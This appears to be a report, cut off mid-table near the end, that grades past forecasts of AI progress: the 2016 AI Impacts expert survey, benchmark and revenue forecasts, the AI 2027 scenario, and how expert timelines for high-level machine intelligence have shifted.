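Less than two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, began a survey with three colleagues. They asked machine learning researchers when AI could do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Unlike Simon and Minsky, the respondents had to attach probabilities to their dates. Many of the dates fell within ten years, so a large batch of these forecasts came due in the middle of 2026.

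### The respondents and the questions

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 people who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the field's leading conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. People with strong views about AI might be more likely to respond, so the team left the subject out of the invitation and kept the survey to about 12 minutes.

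The sample still leaned a little towards newer researchers. Respondents had been in the field for 8.6 years on average, against 11.1 for a random sample of those who did not reply, and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues call these differences small. The differences probably did not matter much, because neither seniority nor citations predicted how soon a respondent expected machines to outperform people at everything.

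Each respondent received four of the 32 tasks at random. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. This left few answers for each question. Only 24 people answered about the computer game StarCraft, roughly a dozen for each version of the question.

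The tasks were defined much more precisely than the "human-level" machines of older forecasts. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints them in full. The Go task, for example, required a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than those players had played. AlphaGo would not have qualified, since it had played perhaps a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000 in his life.

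A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents were to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to, which kept guesses about business strategy out of the forecasts but makes them harder to grade. A public success proves that a task was feasible. If no large laboratory tried the task, though, the lack of a public success is only weak evidence that it was infeasible, and the grader has to judge what a laboratory could have done.

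### Why one count gives 20 tasks and another gives 28

Grace and colleagues reported that respondents gave 20 of the 32 tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years. Patrick Levermore (2023) later published a table of the same survey's medians, which puts 28 of the tasks within ten years. Both counts are correct, but they are based on different ways of combining the answers.

For the paper, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers. The curve $F_i(t)$ gives person $i$'s probability that the task will be feasible within $t$ years. They then averaged the curves of all $n$ people who had answered about the task, including both versions of the question:

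$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The combined date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Levermore's table instead gives the plain median, the middle answer among people who named a year for a 50% chance, which leaves out everyone who answered the other version of the question.

Those other respondents expected success later. Their median probability of success within ten years reached 50% for only 16 of the 32 tasks. The difference in question wording lowers the count from 28 to 16, even before any answers are averaged.

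Averaging the curves can also make the combined date later. Suppose three people put the 50% date at 5, 10 and 60 years, so the median is 10. If their probabilities for arrival within ten years are 90%, 50% and 2%, the average is 47%, so the combined 50% date falls slightly after ten years.

A slight delay changes the count a lot because people like round numbers, and 15 of the plain medians are exactly ten years. Another 13 are shorter, so by the plain medians 28 tasks had reached even odds by the ten-year mark. Eight of the 28 drop out under the paper's method, some of them narrowly. The forecast for a machine that can explain its moves in a game goes from 10 years to 10.2, and the one for a convincing imitation of a new Taylor Swift song goes from 10 to 10.8. The Go task moves much further, from 8.5 years to 17.6.

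For the respondents who gave probabilities for ten years, the median probabilities for all 32 tasks add up to about 13. This is a rough estimate of how many tasks they expected to see done by 2026, since medians do not add up exactly. It is still a fairer target than 20 or 28, because someone who gives 20 tasks a 50% chance each expects only ten of them to be done.

### Levermore's grading in 2023

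Levermore checked the forecasts in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build the system, so he treated tasks forecast for the first five and a half years as due. He counted a task as achieved if an AI system had publicly done it by the time he wrote.

He judged that 10 of the 32 tasks had passed and that the respondents had expected about nine. The ten were:

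- answering simple factual questions, open-ended factual questions and questions with no settled answer
- writing Python code for simple algorithms
- transcribing speech as well as a typical person
- sorting unfamiliar images into classes
- producing a video of a filmed scene from a new angle
- learning to sort very long lists of numbers
- explaining its moves in a game
- playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker

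Some of these verdicts were close, and his 90% interval for the number of passes ran from 7 to 15.

He then scored the forecasts and compared the result with what the respondents would have scored if all their dates had been earlier or later, or if their forecasts had been shuffled among the tasks.

| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Every date 1.5 times later | 0.27 |
| Every date 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
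| As the respondents gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| Shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

Levermore concluded that the respondents had been fairly accurate about the overall speed of progress and about which areas would move fastest. The conclusion about overall speed holds up better than the one about areas.

A reader can recalculate the 0.21 from Levermore's table. For each task, he used the last probability the respondents had given for a date before the deadline, rather than estimating a full curve. A task with a 10% chance by year three and a 50% chance by year ten therefore counted as 10% at a deadline between those years. Six of the ten tasks that passed got only 10% this way, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty. As Levermore acknowledges, this rounding was hard on the respondents.

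The comparison also changes if 10% is the lowest probability allowed throughout. His table then gives about 0.24 for dates 1.5 times later and 0.25 for dates 1.5 times sooner. The respondents' own dates still do best, but by a smaller margin.

There is little evidence that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Someone who expected nine successes out of 32, but didn't know which, could have given every task 28% and scored 0.216, practically the same as the respondents. The shuffled forecasts scored much worse, but Levermore shuffled them only once. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the score would be about 0.27. The respondents' ranking of the tasks therefore contained some information, roughly enough to offset the risk of giving tasks different probabilities.

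There were also few confident forecasts to test. Researchers gave only eight tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved by the deadline, and four of those were achieved. Levermore warned that his count would be too low if laboratories had unpublished successes, and that some of his verdicts were subjective. He also doubted that accuracy over five years is strong evidence of accuracy over forty. He suggested waiting another five years to get about twice as much data.

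### The ten-year forecasts in late 2026

The grades in the table below are this report's own, and neither Levermore nor AI Impacts has endorsed them. They start from Levermore's verdicts, because a task feasible in 2023 is still feasible now. "Early" means a system had publicly done the task by February 2023, before both of its 50% dates. "Late" means no system had done so by then, although the plain median date had passed more than a year earlier. "Open" means this report does not establish whether a system had done the task by 2026.

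| Task | 50% date: plain median (years) | 50% date: combined (years) | Median chance within ten years | Done by February 2023? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Python code | 10 | 8.2 | 50% | Yes | Early |
| Transcribing speech | 10 | 7.8 | 65% | Yes | Early |
| Open-ended factual questions | 10 | 9.8 | 50% | Yes | Early |
| Video from a new angle | 10 | 11.6 | 50% | Yes | Early |
| Explaining game moves | 10 | 10.2 | 30% | Yes | Early |
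| World Series of Poker | 3 | 3.6 | 70% | Yes | Met, timing open |
| Angry Birds | 4 | 3 | 90% | No | Late, 2026 open |
| StarCraft | 5 | 6 | 70% | No | Late, 2026 open |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 | 5.6 | 55% | No | Late, 2026 open |
| 5 km race on two legs | 10 | 11.8 | 30% | No | Open |
| Putnam competition | 35 | 33.8 | 5% | No | Open |
| Publishable theorems | 50 | 43.4 | 5% | No | Open |

So many outcomes are left open partly because of the definition of "feasible". A laboratory that could have built a system in mid-2026 might need until mid-2027 to show it. Levermore reads the definition as still counting a success up to then, so it is too early to record a final failure at ten years. Successes since February 2023 also count if they fit the wording.

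The tasks' exact wording can be hard to meet. The laundry task requires a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing shop employee, so a video of a robot slowly folding a shirt would not be enough. In the StarCraft task, a program must win at least half its games against the best human players using only a video of the screen, so a program that reads unit positions directly from the game's software would not qualify. In the 5 km race, a two-legged robot must beat the fastest human runners through city streets.

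Among the successes, the explanation of game moves is the easiest to dispute. The wording requires only that the explanation feel concise and complete to a layman, not that it give the real reason for the move. A stricter grader might want the real reason, but that would be a different forecast.

Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult, looks like the worst case of a task taking longer than forecast. Respondents who named dates gave a 90% chance of success within six years, by 2022. This task's grade also depends the most on how "feasible" is defined. The task came from a competition at an academic conference, and the best-resourced laboratories may never have cared about winning it. A grader who thinks those laboratories could have succeeded in a year would mark the task as feasible, even though no system had publicly done it.

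StarCraft was less clearly late, because its combined date fell in mid-2022 and the extra year for building a system would have run until mid-2023, a few months after Levermore wrote. Laundry is late on both dates, but only slightly on the combined one.

The forecasts for the two mathematics tasks could turn out to be wrong by much more in the other direction, by being too late. Respondents gave even odds that AI would match the best human entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students, by 2051. The year was 2066 for routinely proving theorems good enough for top journals without help, which includes coming up with the theorems. If both are feasible today, they came 25 and 40 years ahead of those dates. *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international panel of experts lists mathematics among the fields that AI is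 already transforming and that people had believed to be beyond its reach. These dates are therefore the most likely in the survey to prove decades too late, and such early results are a kind of surprise worth studying separately. But AI could be transforming mathematics without being able to do either task.

An overall score for 2026 would require judging all 32 tasks. Scoring only the settled ones would make forecasters who expected fast progress look more accurate than they were, because a task is settled as soon as AI succeeds at it but can stay open for years if AI does not. If Levermore's verdicts are right, the ten successes from 2023 are a minimum. Three more among the other 22 tasks would match the 13 that the respondents' ten-year probabilities implied, and a few more than that would mean the respondents had been too cautious overall.

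### Which areas came early and which came late

The respondents expected a robot to fold laundry well before a program could write simple Python code, with plain medians of 5.5 and 10 years. By February 2023, a program could write the code, but no robot had passed the laundry test.

Other tasks follow the same pattern. By then, AI had passed all five tasks that involved answering questions, explaining moves or writing code. It had passed only poker among the seven tasks that tested how well or how quickly a program could play games, although respondents had given four of the seven even odds of being passed within five years. It had passed none of the three robot tasks. Levermore also described text and code as ahead of the forecasts, and games and robots as behind them.

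Not all the language tasks came early, however. In 2023, AI had still not passed any of the three translation tasks or the high-school history essay, which had to earn high marks and get past plagiarism detectors. The essay task shows how a test can change after someone writes it. In 2016 a plagiarism detector looked mainly for copied passages. If a grader now also uses software that tries to recognise machine-written text, the task is harder than the one the respondents probably had in mind.

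The contrast between games and text may reflect effort as much as difficulty. Respondents had to forecast what a laboratory could do if it tried, but graders mostly see only the tasks that laboratories attempted, so game tasks that nobody pursued will appear to be behind the forecasts. This explanation works less well for laundry, since a robot that folds clothes as fast as a shop worker would have obvious buyers.

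The survey gives forecasters today more reason to trust predictions of how many tasks AI will be able to do than predictions of which tasks it will do first. As of 2023, the respondents had been close on the number of tasks done, but their predictions of which ones were not much better than giving every task the same chance. Even their estimate of the overall pace may no longer be a good guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over much shorter periods against 18 months of recent progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred.

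### How the date for high-level machine intelligence moved

Researchers in the same survey also forecast a much more distant event, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition requires that this be feasible, not that anyone adopt the machines, and it excludes jobs for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The combined forecast in 2016 gave HLMI a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine years. Those nine years ended in 2025 without HLMI, an outcome to which the forecast had given a 90% chance.

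AI Impacts has repeated the survey three times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts conducted the fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents, and the dates below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

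| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Years ahead | All occupations automatable, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, where the researchers' own paper has 2060.)

The date hardly moved for six years, then became 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two, which could have changed the answers, but Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the new venues had similar opinions to the rest. The change in views therefore looks real. It runs in the opposite direction to I. J. Good's revisions, which moved his date later as the years went by.

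Neither kind of movement shows which date is right. But if researchers can shift a forecast by 13 years in about 16 months, a planner should not put much weight on the exact year. Individual answers also varied enormously, yet in 2016 more than half of the respondents who were asked guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive.

The last column gives another reason for caution. Respondents consistently put full automation more than fifty years after HLMI, but it should come no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of one median year. Its combined summary for all tasks or occupations is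 a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

Although the HLMI date moved earlier, Grace and colleagues found that the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with the 2016 results had moved later. This is partly an artefact of the question format. Respondents estimate how many years remain, so even those who think a task is already feasible can't give a date in the past. The 2016 date for winning at poker was early 2020, for example, so any answer in 2023 had to be later. For tasks whose 2016 dates were still ahead in 2023, a later date does suggest that respondents had become less optimistic.

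The newest survey was more than 18 months old when it came out. Only 10% of those invited replied, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts draws its sample. If these staff expect faster progress than academics do, a more representative sample would give an earlier date than 2042.

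In 2016, forecasts differed more by where respondents had studied than by anything else Grace and colleagues measured. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with degrees from North America. For China and the United States, the two countries with the most respondents, the figures were 28 and 76 years. The gap between Asia and North America appeared again in 2022 and 2023.

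A survey that recruited more graduates of Chinese universities would thus have reported a much earlier date, even with the same evidence about AI. The Asian group's 2016 forecast pointed to 2046, and by 2024 the forecast for all respondents was 2042. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say which group was closer. The figures also don't show what researchers working in China expected, because respondents were grouped by the country of their first degree and many of the Asian respondents had moved abroad.

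## Forecasts of one to five years made since 2018

Forecasts for 2042 can't be graded yet, but since 2018 graders have checked a few hundred short-range forecasts about AI. Many included probabilities, and some had prize money attached. Whether the forecasts were too high or too low depends heavily on the subject.

### Mathematics

Forecasters made some of their largest errors in predicting AI progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, which his group had compiled from contest problems, and another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. Forecasters on Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities, competed for $5,000 per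 question. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters had given almost no probability to scores as high as the ones models reached on MATH and MMLU. The best MATH score was 6.9% when they started. They expected it to nearly double, but it rose sevenfold. They forecast about 52% for June 2025, which Steinhardt had thought bold, but a model came within two points of that three years early.

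The Hypermind forecasters were unlucky with the deadline, because the 50.3% result came out the day their forecasts were due. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid another group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and its members gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026. A low score on a benchmark that few people have tried is weak evidence that scores will stay low. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on an older benchmark, LAMBADA, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the paper that introduced it.

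A year later the forecasts were much better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, a little below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was a little above his median for that benchmark. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but again missed MMLU by a wide margin. In 2022 Steinhardt had thought that experts were even worse than the forecasters, but he based that impression on hallway conversations. He suspects that experts try harder when they have to write down a number and can win a little money.

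The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, compared experts with superforecasters on a larger scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022 to answer 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on the AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

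| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Out-of-date knowledge explains some of the gap. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was because they had not heard of Minerva, the model that had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Some of the experts may have heard of it in time.

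The experts were more accurate on AI, but across all 38 questions they and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts were further off on clean energy. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and continuing the trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for MATH, but the Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

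Later forecasts about mathematics were sometimes right and sometimes too high. In a survey for 2025, forecasters expected the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard problems, to be 40%, and it was 40.7%. One public forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, during 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* lists this prediction as false.

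In 2026, however, progress in mathematics again came faster than expected. In January, Planned Obsolescence (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's IMO, and in July several systems got perfect scores. It also gave a 20% chance that AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, and the blog's author considered the forecast beaten "in spirit", although readers doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to publish it. In 2016, researchers had predicted that AI would manage a similar task in 2066.

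### Coding and computer use

AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers who expected fast progress. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the outcomes. The starting scores in the table include results from OpenAI's o3, which some respondents had not seen when they answered.

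| Benchmark | Start | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

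SWE-bench Verified is the only clear case in which respondents expected too much. They reasoned that companies worked hard to score well on it and that scores, once they start rising, tend to approach the maximum quickly. But all the models Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87% of the problems, so the forecast of 88% required a single model to solve more than all of them combined.

On Cybench, some respondents underestimated progress because they reasoned from how hard the tasks looked and ignored the trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. Respondents also underestimated increases in OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its own models could be. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological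 and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. Those probabilities give a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, but three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy.

Forecasters on a more conventional panel have underestimated progress by a wider margin. Since June 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has collected monthly forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public. Its 339 experts come from universities, companies and policy organisations (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming contest tasks. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's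 *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

This looks like five years of progress in a few weeks partly because the set contained only 15 problems, so 33% means five of them. A reader of the institute's post noted that the four leading models at the time of the survey had each solved just one. Together, they had solved three different problems, or 20%. Anyone who had looked at which problems at least one model could solve would have started from a higher figure than the best single score.

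Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP panellists also forecast METR's task horizon, in this case the longest task that any model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. This exceeded the public's median and was about 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year.

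### The pace of the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a widely discussed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected faster progress in 2025 than occurred. In this detailed scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). The scenario projected that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise 13 points to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only 2.5 points.

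The 65% depends a good deal on how the authors averaged. They first averaged within each category so that compute, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Without this grouping, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. The graph that accompanied the scenario also had an error in its curve for METR's task horizon. Progress on the task horizon was 66% as fast as on that curve, but 104% as fast as in a typical run of the underlying model in which AI takes over coding on the scenario's date.

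Progress was also behind the prediction for how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research, mainly because the authors lowered their estimate of the speed-up that already existed in early 2025. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project (2026) says this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh. The speed-up grew during 2025, but from a lower starting point than they had assumed.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) revised the overall figure to roughly 70–90%. This doesn't establish that progress sped up, because the new figure leaves out some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been far behind.

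Progress at less than 100% of the scenario's pace can still be faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median date of 2030 for an AI that could outdo human programmers. At 60% of the scenario's pace, the authors calculate, AI would reach a similar but slightly easier milestone in early 2028. Their own dates became later during 2025, but in the first quarter of 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, moved his median for the easier milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

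### Revenue and investment

The AI Digest respondents were more optimistic about AI than most people, yet they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue (the current rate of sales, scaled up to a year) of only $16 billion by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the starting figure. The survey gave respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and 3.4 times Epoch AI's figure would have been about $22 billion. On that calculation, the old figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion gap. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, rather than 3.4-fold.

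*AI 2027* was more accurate on revenue, forecasting $18 billion for OpenAI, which made about $20 billion. Its valuation forecast was too optimistic. The leading company in its scenario reached a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that until October.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, has also had difficulty predicting deals and markets. Of its 69 graded forecasts from 2018 to 2025, the State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, which is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. In an analysis of the forecasts up to 2024, also with half credit, the scores were 75% for industry and its products, 63% for research, 44% for hardware, and 38% for both investment and geopolitics. Those last two categories had four forecasts each, so one different verdict would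 change a category's score considerably. The report grades its own forecasts, though it publishes a reason for each verdict. It gives no probabilities, so a reader can't tell how confident the forecasters were about the misses.

### Robotics, adoption and public attention

Few of these exercises tested forecasts of what robots can do. The State of AI Report's worst recent miss, by its own account, was a forecast that investment in humanoid robots would trail off because the machines had not found a market. Investment held up better than forecast, but that doesn't show whether the robots improved faster than expected. The 2016 survey's forecast about folding laundry, which predicted too early a date, is still more informative about physical skills.

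Forecasts of adoption have a slightly better record. *AI 2027* predicted that personal assistants able to order food or manage a budget would appear in 2025 but struggle to find wide use, and its authors judge that this happened. It also predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs, which its authors don't think was especially common. The Planned Obsolescence forecasts for 2026 gave an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, from invitations to cake. In August the writer could not tell whether any system could do this. AI clearly still could not organise a wedding, which the forecasts had given a 20% chance.

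The larger adoption forecasts have not reached their target dates, and their starting points are uncertain. LEAP's median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US working hours by 2030. The panellists saw a current figure of 2%, but the economists who had estimated it later gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%. The forecast is nine times the original figure and a little more than four times the middle of the new range. Murphy and colleagues use the middle of the range, so the growth they report is smaller than the panellists thought they were predicting.

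Forecasters have overestimated public attention to AI. The AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share rose from about 0.4% to 0.625%. A few respondents had expected more than 5%, because of job losses and safety fears. According to the August 2026 update, public attention was also the biggest error in *AI 2027*, though its authors wonder whether they chose a poor measure, because they think people talk about AI much more than they did a year earlier.

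*AI 2027* also forecast that by mid-2026 China's leaders would have merged the country's AI projects and made acquiring computing power a high priority. The AI Futures Project says it would probably have heard if they had. The scenario's technical forecast for China was more accurate. It put the leading Chinese company about six months behind the best American models. An estimate from the Epoch Capabilities Index puts the lag at about four months, though the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests the actual lag may be longer.

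### Do forecasters always underestimate AI?

Forecasts in a Metaculus tournament were not biased in either direction overall, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy (2023) of the 69 questions, out of 111, that had clear answers by June 2023. Because its questions went beyond benchmarks, the tournament is a fairer test than the MATH results, from which many people concluded that forecasters always underestimate AI. Forecasters in the tournament expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they expected too much, they tended to be far off, with the outcome more often below their 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th.

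The analyst doubts that every one of these questions measured AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and most of the forecasts came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT. *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* notes that an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions found weak evidence that Metaculus users had expected more AI progress than occurred. Individuals who make bold public claims have also overestimated progress. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false.

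The claim is wrong as stated, but there is good evidence that forecasters have tended to underestimate future scores on benchmarks where scores were still far from the maximum, and that superforecasters have done so more than AI experts. Even the unusually optimistic AI Digest respondents underestimated two of the five benchmarks by more than ten points. They overestimated progress where scores were already high, as on SWE-bench Verified.

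This pattern could exaggerate how fast AI is becoming useful. Planned Obsolescence estimates that this year's milestones have come 30–50% faster than predicted, but warns that they were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI. Revenue is the best evidence that forecasters underestimated more than test results, because customers were paying for AI.

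### From one year to ten

Someone who needs a forecast for 2036 might look for people who were right about 2025. This makes sense if those forecasters' views of the distant future depend on claims that events can test sooner. The AI Futures Project tests its scenario this way. Its researchers write down a detailed path, measure how fast events are following it, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. If events had gone in a different direction altogether, the researchers would have had reason to abandon the path.

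Some short and long forecasts also failed together. Hypermind's forecasters predicted scores that were too low on MATH for both 2022 and 2025, and LEAP's experts did the same on LiveCodeBench Pro for 2026 and look too low for 2030. In each case, though, a single result passed the nearer forecast and matched or almost matched the later one, so the two errors are not independent. The political forecasts of Tetlock and colleagues also offer some support for a link between short-range and long-range accuracy, because accuracy lasted longer where specialists already had an advantage in short-range forecasts.

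People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree completely about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about whether high scores bring human-level AI closer, so being right about the scores would not settle their disagreement. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts from people who expected HLMI by 2030 and from people who expected it later scored about equally well, a result the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also reports.

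The existential risk tournament produced a similar result. Accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The accurate forecasters held no distinctive view of those risks, so a planner could not use short-range accuracy to choose between the estimates. Accurate short-range forecasters may still be better at long-range questions, but this can't be checked until the outcomes for 2100 are known.

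Errors in growth also compound. Revenue grew by a multiple about 1.4 times as large as the AI Digest respondents expected. If that error recurred every year for ten years, the final forecast would be too low by a factor of almost thirty. But errors need not repeat. Steinhardt's 2023 results were good a year after forecasters had failed on the same benchmarks, which also suggests that one year's record is an unreliable guide to the next year's.

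A short deadline can make forecasters look worse than a longer one would. The 2018 State of AI report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The 2019 report marked this as a miss, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The forecast had identified the right issue but expected it too soon. It would have been useful to someone planning ten years ahead only if it had given a later deadline from the start.

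Direct comparisons of accuracy over different forecast spans are scarce. In the Metaculus tournament, Open Philanthropy found no clear difference in accuracy between questions that resolved within a year and those that took about two. But the forecasts were only slightly better than random guesses within the allowed range, so accuracy could not have fallen much further. Metaculus has reported that its AI forecasts as a whole comfortably beat simple baselines, but this doesn't show how accuracy changes for forecasts of up to ten years.

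The existential risk tournament will provide a better test in 2030, when another group of its questions resolves, eight years after participants answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

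## Kinds of technological surprise

Military planners have a scheme for sorting surprises by the kind of mistake the forecaster made. A forecaster who predicts too low a benchmark score needs a wider interval next time, but one who doesn't know that a company has already exceeded that score needs better information about current performance. Most surprises in AI fit the scheme, though often under two headings at once.

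### The warning office's four types

In 2009 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a symposium on technology that might surprise American forces. The participants found they had no standard definition of "technology surprise". The sponsor, the Defense Intelligence Agency's warning office, gave them one with four types, according to the Academies' *Current Technology Surprise Problems*. A committee advising the US Army adopted this definition in the Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026).

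| Type | Example from 2009 | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A major breakthrough in science or engineering | none | American stealth aircraft |
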